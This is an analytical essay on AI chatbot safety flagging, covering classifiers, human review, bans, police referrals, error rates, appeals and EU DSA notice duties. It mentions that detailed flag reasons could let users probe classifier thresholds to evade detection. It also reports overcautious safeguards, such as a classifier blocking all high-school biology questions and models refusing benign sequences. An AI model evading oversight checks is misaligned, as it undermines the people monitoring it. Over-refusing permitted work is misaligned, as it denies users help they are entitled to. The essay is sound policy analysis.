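# Who should be told when an AI safety system flags a conversation

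## What happens when a conversation is flagged

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, scan conversations for signs of planned violence, child sexual abuse, fraud, malware and other harms. Most of the scanning is automatic. When a system finds something that looks harmful or against the rules, it marks, or "flags", the conversation or the whole account. People can also flag conversations, for instance by reporting a shared chat. The company's response ranges from doing nothing to calling the police, and at each step it has to decide whom to tell.

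In a hypothetical case, a novelist has spent weeks working with a chatbot on a thriller about an attack on a concert hall. One evening she asks how her character might get a weapon past the door staff and how long he would have before the police arrived.

### From score to referral

Alongside the chatbot runs a safety classifier, a model that scores text or images for a kind of harm. Suppose the classifier for violence gives her message 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company has set its threshold at 0.80. The message is over the line, so the system raises a flag. The score mostly reflects how closely her words resemble the words of someone planning an attack, and a good thriller resembles that quite closely. With the threshold at 0.95 she would have passed unnoticed, and so might somebody with a real plan. (How often flags land on the wrong person is the next section's subject.)

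A flag can come from several messages taken together. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post on how the company handles violence, a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern across one long conversation or several. Looking at the longer record could help the novelist, because weeks of chapter drafts look like a book, but it could also hurt, because weeks of questions about the same building could look like preparation for violence.

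The system then responds automatically, before any human has seen the chat. It may block the answer, show a warning, or send the request to a more restricted model (rerouting). It may also do nothing visible to the user and queue the conversation for review. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI added a harsher option. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's announcement that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily pause the account after several such endings.

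A refusal doesn't prove that a conversation has been flagged. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for violent tactics, whether or not a classifier is running. Under the October rules, ChatGPT will also decline to reconstruct past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If the novelist wanted to model her chapter on a real massacre, ChatGPT would give her little detail even if no system had flagged her account, so she has no good way to tell whether one had.

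A person may then review the flagged conversation. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss it as low risk, find that it broke the rules, or pass it up for closer study. OpenAI describes this review as what happens whenever an account or conversation is flagged, but on its general moderation page, *Transparency & content moderation*, it says only that staff "may review" flagged content. The second description is more plausible at ChatGPT's scale. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, gives human reviewers a smaller role. In *Abuse monitoring*, Microsoft says it may add human review when automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. An employee then confirms or corrects the automated label.

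If the reviewer scrolls up and finds nine chapters of a thriller, the matter probably ends there, and the novelist never hears of it. But if she kept the manuscript in a word processor and brought the chatbot only her practical questions, the reviewer sees a stranger asking how to get a weapon into a concert hall. The company may then take an enforcement action, which is anything it does in response to a flag, from blocking an answer to banning the user. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

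The last stage is referral, in which a provider chooses to pass a user's details to the police or another outside body. OpenAI sends cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the overall risk. It notifies police when the conversations point to an imminent and credible danger to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because a person with real plans may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. The novelist has mentioned at least two of these while writing about her character. Constantin reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

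Banning an account and referring it to the police are separate decisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting without telling the police. Anthropic has made referrals too. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, retells press accounts of a Florida arrest that came after automated monitoring flagged a user's messages about shooting up a sheriff's office, a review team read them, and the company reported them. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has never published who decides to make a referral, how fast, or at what threshold. The complaint is fair and also applies to the earlier stages, since OpenAI's post gives the order of its steps in some detail but none of the scores or cut-offs.

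### What the companies say they look for and do

The two companies do publish lists of their methods. OpenAI's automated detection, as its moderation page sets it out, uses

- classifiers;
- reasoning models, which are language models that work through a case step by step before giving a verdict;
- hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known illegal material;
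- blocklists and other automated systems.

OpenAI also receives reports from users and outsiders. It can warn users, limit or terminate their access, block the sharing of particular content, remove search results, restrict custom versions of ChatGPT (called GPTs), or remove posts from its forums. When choosing among these actions, it considers the law, how severe the violation is, and whether the user has violated its rules before.

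OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the typical response is a warning or a blocked answer, and that a ban follows only in "a very limited set of circumstances."

Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a different harm, and hash-matching that checks uploaded images for known child sexual abuse material. To monitor computer-use features and possible hacking, the company also summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal misuse by an account whose separate requests all look innocent.

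One of Anthropic's listed actions, "response steering", has no counterpart on OpenAI's moderation page. When a classifier suspects a violation, such as an attempt to write spam, the system can change Claude's answer by adding instructions to its system prompt (the standing text that the model receives with the conversation). The user sees only the changed answer. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether. It also issues warnings to accounts and, in severe cases, terminates them. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes an intermediate measure, in which the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for someone who repeatedly breaks the rules, then lift the setting after a period of few or no violations. The same page says that the filters produce both false positives and false negatives.

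After having conversations flagged on two or three evenings, the novelist might be talking to a Claude with a lower tolerance for violence than her neighbour's. Whether anyone should tell her depends on exactly what they would be telling her.

### Existence, action and reason

"Telling someone about a flag" can mean disclosing that the flag exists, that the company acted on it, or why it acted. These are often separate. When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the company may have taken no action to disclose. When the company closes an account, the user will find out at the next login even if nobody tells them, but may not know which message led to the closure.

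Reasons also vary in detail. The company could name the rule ("our policy on violence"), identify the message, or disclose the classifier and the score. A bare notice is any message that a flag or an action has occurred. A statement of reasons also gives the rule, the facts behind the decision and the way to contest it.

In May 2026, OpenAI's moderation page included this sentence about enforcement actions: "we may notify you with details and reasons for our decision." The July update, titled *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* in its Italian edition, keeps the sentence and replaces the email address for appeals with a form. The word "may" does not commit OpenAI to notifying users, though the company has less choice where the law gives them a right to reasons. The sentence also covers only cases in which OpenAI took action, so it does not apply to the flag that a reviewer dismissed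 after reading nine chapters.

In practice, OpenAI sends many of these messages. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension" and directs users to the appeal link in the email they received. It gives separate directions for people who have lost access and received no email. Some of those emails may have been sent but not arrived, but OpenAI evidently expects some users to lose access without being notified.

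Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* sounds firmer, stating that the company warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. But its transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting*, lists a warning as one of several steps the company "may" take. A policy writer who wants users to be able to count on a notice would have to choose between saying that the company warns users and saying that it may.

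### Who could be told

The novelist is only one possible recipient. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, two parties are involved at first, she and the company. Many people reach these models through somebody else's product, though, a writing app for example, and that brings in a third party before anyone has thought of parents or police. Each could do something different with the news:

- The end user, the person talking to the AI system, could stop, explain herself or appeal. She could also reword the request and try again.
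- The developer, who builds an app on someone else's model, could deal with the one customer responsible. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests warning, slowing down or suspending repeat offenders.
- The provider, which makes the model and usually runs it, could restrict the account and improve its detection. It often knows first, but a developer with its own classifier may catch something that the provider missed.
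- A parent, or a trusted contact whom an adult user has chosen in advance, could check on the person face to face, which no company can do.
- The police could find the user, assess the threat and prevent an attack.
- A regulator could look for a failure that runs through many cases and order the company to fix it. It would seldom want a single flag; what it receives is normally an incident report, an account of a serious safety event.

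Each of them also needs different information. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers (developers who connect their apps to Claude by software) on the level of violations across the developer's entire account. The maker of the writing app might learn from such a warning that some of its users are causing problems, but have to work out which ones. Anthropic can locate the violations more precisely if the developer attaches an ID to each user's requests, and it asks developers to scramble the IDs cryptographically to protect users' privacy.

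Parents, by contrast, know whom an alert is about but get no access to the conversations. When OpenAI's system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. Since July 2026, Constantin reported, OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October, it was still preparing a similar alert for paused accounts.

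### Fairness, evasion and the law

The simplest argument for telling the person flagged is fairness. Classifiers and reviewers make mistakes, and people can't contest a decision they don't know about, such as a quiet tightening of the filters on their account. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Users could appeal those bans because they knew about them. The figures don't give an error rate for flags, because the bans also cover matters such as use from unsupported countries, and most banned users never appealed.

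Notifying users can also help the people the flag was meant to catch. Someone who learns that their third message tripped the violence classifier can rewrite it, and with enough tries can work out where the threshold lies. The more useful a reason is to a novelist who was flagged by mistake, the more useful it is to someone trying to evade the classifier. The company often can't tell the two apart, which is probably why it flagged the novelist.

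The law limits the company's choice about whom to tell. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, once they know of it, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports on child safety in the first half of 2026. The company must make such a report regardless of the user's interest in being told first. Companies also have legal duties to inform the public. In the cover letter to its 2025 transparency report for the EU, OpenAI cites two articles of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that require periodic public reports on content moderation, including the use of automated tools. These reports give total numbers of decisions, so the novelist couldn't learn from one whether any decision was about her.

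## How often flags are wrong, and which ones justify telling anyone

The novelist's message scored 0.87. That would mean an 87% chance that she is planning an attack only if the company had calibrated the classifier, so that 87 of every 100 messages with that score came from people with real plans. Mass murder is so rare that hardly any message would justify an 87% estimate. So before deciding whom to tell, a company has to grade the flag on how likely it is to be right (confidence) and how bad the harm would be if it is (severity).

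The company needs both grades because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A wrong flag for spam might lead to an irritating email, while a wrong flag for a planned shooting can send armed police to a novelist's home, and a missed one can lead to deaths. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares this with medicine, where people testing for infectious disease often accept extra false positives to avoid missing contagious patients. Medical professionals then look into the individual cases, which makes the extra false positives tolerable.

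### A detector that is wrong once in 10,000

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are planning violence. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the other users. Because there are almost a billion other users, it flags about 100,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are actually planning violence, is 90 out of 100,090, or about 0.09%.

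Write *p* for the base rate (the share of users who really are planning violence), *h* for the share of those users whom the detector catches, and *f* for the share of innocent users whom it flags. Then

precision = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Chouldechova (2017) showed that an identity relates these quantities for any classifier, so better engineering can't remove the constraint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates this result. With a base rate of one in ten million, at least half the detector's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one person in 11 million.

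The same detector would do far better on a common offence. If a million of the billion users were running scams, the detector would produce 900,000 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. A company therefore can't use one accuracy figure for its classifier to justify notifying people about every kind of harm.

When only 0.09% of flagged users are real planners, a flag justifies having a person read the conversation and very little else. Sending every flag to the police would report 100,000 other people along with the 90 real planners, and warning every flagged user would accuse about 1,100 innocent people for each planner. Reading the conversations is feasible, since all of them would take about 8,300 hours at five minutes each.

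Now suppose the reviewers keep 80% of the true cases and 0.5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true and 500 false, a precision of about 13%. The reviewers also dismiss 18 real planners, in addition to the 10 that the detector missed. The novelist is probably among the 500 if she kept her manuscript in a word processor, where the reviewers couldn't see it.

If only one in eight flagged users is a real planner, a flag justifies a deeper investigation and perhaps a temporary limit on the account in the meantime, but permanent bans would hit seven innocent users for every real planner. Whether a flag justifies calling the police depends on the severity of the threat. Calling them does more good than harm only if the harm it averts in a real case is more than about seven times the harm it does to an innocent person. A bombing planned for tomorrow easily meets that threshold.

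The police couldn't look into 100,000 people in time to avert much, even if a massacre arguably passes the test at 0.09%, where the ratio is about 1,100 to one. Reading the chats first improves the odds about 160-fold with little effort, and another round of investigation could improve them again. If that round kept nine in ten of the true cases and one in ten of the false ones, about 65 true and 50 false cases would remain.

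The shakiest assumption here is that reviewers are equally accurate whatever the detector sends them. Some evidence from face recognition suggests otherwise. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people had more trouble spotting an algorithm's wrong face matches when the algorithm used a stricter threshold. That makes sense, since the wrong matches that pass a strict threshold are close lookalikes. A stricter violence classifier might likewise stop flagging obvious jokes and leave reviewers with harder cases, such as fiction. Conversations differ from faces, partly because a reviewer can scroll up for context, but a company that tightens its classifier shouldn't assume that its reviewers will stay as accurate.

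### What outside tests have found

Flagging systems raise false alarms, and some widely used ones also miss most of what they are supposed to catch. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between humans. The systems were OpenAI's moderation endpoint (a classifier that developers can call from their own software), Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand. The team ran each transcript through each system five times and used the majority result.

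Although the material included talk of suicide and abuse, OpenAI's endpoint flagged only 2% of it and ShieldGemma 1%. Llama Guard flagged 28%, but about nine-tenths of those flags were for specialised advice, which therapists routinely give. OpenAI's endpoint caught 9% of the therapist's harmful or inappropriate replies, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. But Llama Guard was barely better than chance at telling harmful material from harmless. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two) was 0.51, and random guessing would score 0.50.

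The labels are somewhat uncertain. On the first 25 transcripts, the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study also tested the endpoint, not ChatGPT itself. The result is still relevant to ChatGPT because OpenAI applies a specially trained version of the endpoint to shared ChatGPT conversations and to GPTs, according to its EU report for 2024.

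Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, started from failures that had really happened. They collected 68 publicly documented conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved, wrote a corrected version of each, and ran both sets through ten moderation systems. For comparison, they also gave the job to three general-purpose language models. A selection of the results:

| System | Harmful conversations caught (of 68) | False-positive rate | Precision |
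|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 3% | 97% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 29% | 71% |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 8% | 92% |

Over a third of the incidents the researchers reviewed involved misinformation, which a filter can't recognise without access to the facts. This partly explains the low catch rates. The researchers warn against using such a small set as a quantitative benchmark, and the language models they tested are now old.

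The precision column is easy to misread because half of the test conversations were harmful. At GPT-4o's two rates, a system in the billion-user example would flag about 76 million innocent people while finding 90 planners, and its precision would fall from 92% to roughly one in 850,000. To interpret a vendor's precision figure, readers need to know how much of the test set was harmful.

### What the companies publish about their own classifiers

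The lowest published figure comes from Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, an explainer from the United Nations University (UNU), adds that a lightweight first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges and passes them to a second classifier. About 99 in 100 of those first flags therefore end without a refusal, so a first-stage flag alone does not justify telling anyone. UNU calls the 0.05% a false-positive rate, down from 0.38% in the earlier version, but it is the share of all traffic refused, including any correct refusals, so the true false-positive rate is probably a little lower.

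The figure is also per exchange, not per person. If errors fell at random, someone with 1,000 exchanges a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, errors cluster among the same people.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, and its classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The test was small, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar result from a larger one by the company Vals AI. Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate science questions fell from 93% to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

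Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, because misuse could be catastrophic, and sent them to a less capable model. In August it retrained the classifier and cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, but conceded that false positives would "inevitably" remain. It didn't publish what share of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes. A flag from such a classifier mostly shows that the question was about biology. That may justify switching models, but it would be a very poor reason to contact a student's university.

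False-alarm rates can differ widely even between models from one company. In the screening tests in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxin sequences (76%) but far fewer benign ones (7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind.

EU law should have produced better figures than these, because the European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the things that online services must report. The section on this in OpenAI's report for 2024 describes how staff review violations and cites a 42% improvement on an internal test, but gives no error rate. OpenAI has promised a separate safety report for early 2027. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the announcement doesn't list the metrics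 that report will contain.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Without error rates, people turn to appeals. In the first half of 2026, the latest period Anthropic has reported, about 3.5% of banned users appealed and 10.6% of those appeals succeeded, so the company reversed roughly 0.4% of its 11.4 million bans. A defender of the company could quote the 0.4%, while a critic could apply the 10.6% to every ban and estimate 1.2 million mistakes.

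I wouldn't trust either number.

Innocent users are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, which makes the critic's figure too high. The defender's figure counts everyone who gave up, missed the email or lost a valid appeal as rightly banned. Both figures also include bans that had nothing to do with harmful chats.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, so 4.2% of appeals succeeded. The success rate has since more than doubled. Anthropic counted 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the first half of 2026. The success rate could have risen because classifiers got worse, reviewers became more generous, or the mix of bans changed.

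OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. For content moderation it links to the company's EU reports, the latest of which covers 2025. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under "suspension" and counts each action separately when it takes several on one piece of content. A reversal rate calculated by dividing reversals by suspensions would therefore count warnings as suspensions.

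Other platforms appear to do worse. The European Commission reports that platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. When an outside body reverses a decision, the reversal may reflect procedure more than error. The Appeals Centre settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many default rulings for users in cases where the platform never supplied the content.

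Appeals also leave out any measure that the company hid from the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it took a backlash in June 2026 for Anthropic to agree to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns. Users don't appeal when they aren't flagged, so reversals don't include the cases the classifier missed. A much better guide would be a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, judged by reviewers who don't know which ones the classifier flagged. OpenAI already has human raters check its systems' outputs periodically, so it could presumably publish similar results.

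### Grading a flag

OpenAI already sorts developers' GPT-5 requests by risk, according to its *Safety checks*. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. Counting repeated flags is sensible but can mislead. A novelist working on a violent book will set off the violence classifier every evening until she finishes it, and the tenth flag adds little evidence to the first because both have the same innocent cause.

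For deciding whom to tell, confidence is high when a flagged case is more likely real than not, given how common the harm is. If the harm is rare, a person nearly always has to read the context to reach that level of confidence. A match with a known illegal image is an exception, because it identifies the file itself. Severity is high when the harm would be grave and hard to undo, such as death, serious injury or child abuse. The table gives a starting point for each combination of confidence and severity, but any legal duty to report takes precedence.

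| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Tell no outsider. Keep the flag briefly for quality checks. If the system blocked something, tell the user so without accusing them. | Tell no outsider yet. Have a person read the context quickly and investigate further if doubt remains. |
| High confidence | Tell the user which rule they broke. Tell the developer if the user came through its app and it can act. | Consider telling whoever can prevent the harm. Decide separately whether and when to tell the user. |

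The 572 cases left after review in the billion-user example belong in the table's top-right cell, because seven in eight are false alarms. Signs of an imminent attack can justify acting before confidence reaches one half, since waiting may leave no time to stop it. The novelist's flag also starts in the top-right cell, but it no longer belongs in the table if the reviewer finds her chapters.

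## Telling the user: notice, reasons and appeal

Suppose the reviewer never sees the nine chapters, concludes that the novelist may be planning an attack, and closes her account. She will probably want to know which messages led to the closure, what rule they broke and how to request another review. Social media users have demanded the same things for years, so the existing standards for notice and appeal come from social media. They work fairly well for closed chatbot accounts but are rather poorly suited to cases where only a single answer is blocked.

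### What platforms owe their users

In 2018, human rights organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards for how internet companies should treat people whose posts or accounts they restrict. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Reddit, have endorsed them. A broader coalition wrote a more detailed second version in 2020 and 2021.

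Under the second version, a company should notify every user whose content it removes, whose account it suspends, or whom it otherwise acts against for breaking its rules. The notice should identify the content, cite the specific clause of its rules, explain how the company found the content, and, unless the law forbids it, disclose any government involvement. It should also explain how to appeal, and the user should be able to read it even after losing the account. A company can make exceptions, such as for spam, phishing or malware, as long as it publishes those exceptions. Someone who took no part in the original decision should review any appeal, consider anything new that the user sends, and explain the outcome.

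Notice is fair to the user, and it also helps the company judge the conversation correctly. Once the novelist knows that the company has mistaken her research for a plan, she can send the nine chapters that would probably clear her.

The coalition didn't design its principles as a template for regulation, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes many of the same things compulsory. In the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union (2022), Article 17 applies to "hosting services", which store information that users provide, at the users' request. A hosting service must send a statement of reasons when it restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. The restrictions that count are hiding, removing or demoting content, cutting off payments, suspending or ending the service in whole or in part, and suspending or closing the account. The statement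 must contain at least

- what the company did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
- the facts it relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on somebody's report or on its own investigation;
- whether it used automation to find the content or to make the decision;
- for illegal content, the legal ground and why the content falls under it;
- for a breach of the terms, the clause and why the content breaks it;
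- how the user can contest the decision, whether through the company, an outside body or the courts.

The statement must be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which leaves some room to hold back details that would help people evade detection. The company must send it by the day the restriction starts. The company is exempt if it has no contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive bulk advertising, or if it is carrying out an order from a public authority under Article 9. Article 17 has no exception for users whom the company has reported to the police under Article 18.

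Article 17's list of restrictions doesn't include flags, so even if the article covered every part of ChatGPT, the novelist would have no right under it to hear about a flag that a reviewer dismissed. A warning alone isn't on the list either, although OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in its EU figures.

Articles 20 and 21 let users challenge decisions, but they apply only to "online platforms", meaning hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Most small companies are exempt. A platform must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after it tells them about a decision. It can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint, and if the complaint shows that the original decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

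A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute settlement body independent of the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The user pays little or nothing, and if they win, the platform covers the fees and the user's reasonable expenses. But the platform doesn't have to follow the decision, and the user can still sue.

### Does the DSA cover a private chat?

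The DSA entered into force in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law's drafters had posts, shops and search results in mind, and lawyers have argued since then about which of its categories a chatbot falls into.

Hacker and colleagues (2023) argue against treating a chatbot as a hosting service, because people who type prompts are requesting information and can hardly be said to provide it when the model writes the text. They also rely on an EU court judgment under which a company can stop counting as a host when it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting what its users post. A chatbot interferes far more than that, because it writes the content itself.

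Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) set out this argument in *Between search and platform* and reply that it should focus on users' prompts. They accept that OpenAI doesn't "host" ChatGPT's answers, but users write the prompts and OpenAI stores them. People return to old conversations, share them and continue them weeks later, so by using the product they implicitly ask OpenAI to keep what they typed. They add that a recital to the DSA uses the phrase "direct request" about spreading information to the public but not about storing it, so they think an indirect request is enough for storage.

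Lorente and Gardhouse have the stronger argument on bans. When OpenAI closes an account because of what the user typed, it is acting on information that the user provided and the company kept. The judgment about neutrality concerned a host's protection from liability for other people's content, not whether the host owes its own users an explanation. Their argument is weakest on whether the user "requested" storage, because OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, and a user who picks that setting is hardly asking for them to be stored.

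The objection from Hacker and colleagues is much stronger for blocked answers, because the company is withholding the model's text, not the user's. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) similarly think it is far from obvious that content moderation under the DSA extends to chatbots, because the DSA defines it as action against information "provided by recipients of the service".

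Paying users can build custom GPTs and publish them for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that these make ChatGPT partly an online platform, with the complaint rights that follow. Private prompts don't make it one, because they never reach the public. Lorente and Gardhouse think shared links to conversations don't either, since ChatGPT has no public directory where strangers could find them.

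If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, a user in the EU would have roughly these rights:

| What happens | Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Complaint and outside review (Articles 20 and 21) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes a public custom GPT | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI closes an account over private chats | Yes | Disputable |
| OpenAI sends a warning and does nothing else | Probably not | Probably not |
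| ChatGPT blocks one answer | Probably not | Probably not |
| A reviewer dismisses a flag | No | No |

Whether Articles 20 and 21 cover the account closure is disputable. It depends on how much of ChatGPT counts as a platform because of the public GPTs. OpenAI could argue that the articles apply only to the GPTs. A banned user could reply that OpenAI closed one account, which gave access to everything.

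The EU has since classified ChatGPT, but without settling this dispute. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine", a label for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, most of which concern risks to society as a whole, such as illegal content, harm to minors and interference with elections.

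Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can respond to prompts, including by searching the web. Many conversations involve no search, and the novelist's may be one of them. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search, and that they are only part of its user base there. It adds that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

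Vermeulen and Lemoine cite Snapchat as a precedent. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, and it could likewise leave out private chats with ChatGPT. But very large services must also assess risks from their "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as one. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of private chats, perhaps including the risk of wrongful bans, but the novelist wouldn't gain a right to be told why she was banned.

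The duties in Article 14 may be the most useful to her, and they apply to search engines whether or not they are hosts. A company's terms must describe how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review, and it must apply its rules proportionately. Very large search engines must also publish a short, plain summary of their terms that covers the available remedies. She could therefore look up how OpenAI handles people in general and what she can do about it, but she wouldn't learn anything about her own case.

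A company writing its policy now can promise users a full statement of reasons without waiting for a court to decide how the law classifies chatbots. By the time it closes an account, its reviewer should already know the rule and messages involved and the reasons for the decision, so writing the statement takes very little extra work. If the company can't provide the information Article 17 lists, it probably shouldn't close the account.

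### Where chats differ from posts

Removing a post affects its readers as well as its author, which is one reason campaigners treat removals as a matter of free expression. A private chat has no audience, and if a chatbot declines one question from a novelist, she loses an answer she may be able to find in a library. A formal appeal would be out of proportion to that loss.

But the lack of an audience also removes a safeguard. When a platform deletes a journalist's post, followers may notice and complain. Nobody else can see that the novelist's chatbot has stopped helping her, so if the company doesn't tell her why, its mistake may never be discovered. A ban can also harm her more than one on a social network would, if her account contains months of notes and drafts.

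A refusal gives the user some notice, because she can see that she didn't get an answer. How much more she can work out depends on the rule behind the refusal. Stanusch and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in ten languages with questions about the 2024 European and US elections. They distinguish "passive" moderation, which changes the model through further training, from "active" moderation, which adds a layer that stops the answer. One such layer produced the message "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results".

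That is tolerable for elections, because the topic was the problem and the user can look elsewhere. After a question about the door staff at a concert hall, the same words would leave the novelist wondering whether the company objects to the topic, to her phrasing or to her. She couldn't easily learn the rule by experience either, because Stanusch and colleagues found major inconsistencies between languages, so a question that one user can ask in English might get another user blocked in Portuguese.

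The largest practical difference is the number of cases. A platform can send a notice for every post it removes. But if Anthropic sent one for every first-stage flag from its jailbreak classifier (about 5.5% of exchanges), someone who sends 20 messages a day would receive about one notice a day on average, almost always for a harmless exchange. They would soon stop reading the notices and might miss an important one.

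It makes more sense to tie notice to what the company does to the user. If a flag changes the answer, the company should briefly tell the user, arguably even for the changes that companies now make without telling anyone. If the consequences outlast the conversation, as with a warning on file or a ban, the user should get reasons and an appeal.

Human review of those appeals is affordable. At five minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals from the first half of 2026 would take about 33,000 hours, or about 35 people working full time for six months. Difficult cases would take longer, but even an average of 20 minutes per appeal would require only about 140 people.

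### Do explanations change what people do?

Fairness would justify explaining a ban even if the explanation changed nobody's behaviour. Companies also hope that users who understand a rule will stop breaking it, and some evidence from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community, supports this. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) linked explanations for removed posts to fewer later removals. In a separate survey, Jhaver and colleagues found that people who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. Neither study was an experiment, and moderators may have given explanations mainly to users who seemed likely to listen.

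Users may not take in the reason they are sent. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) presents a system the researchers built to handle appeals from people banned from r/pics, a Reddit community. In a pilot, 34 banned users completed the system's appeal form, and 11 of them wrote that they didn't know why they had been banned, even though the ban message gave the reason. Some may have been pretending not to know. The researchers then made users copy the reason from the ban message into the form before continuing.

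They then ran a randomised experiment for four months in 2022, with 880 banned users who appealed. For 438 of them, the appeal went straight to the moderators, as usual. The other 442 first had to fill in a form that asked what they had done and why, how they might behave in future, and which rule they had broken. They also had to pick out acceptable comments from a list of five. Only 131 finished, although the form took a median of under five minutes. The moderators saw 70% fewer appeals and far fewer abusive ones, and they granted 42 appeals in this group, compared with 48 in the other.

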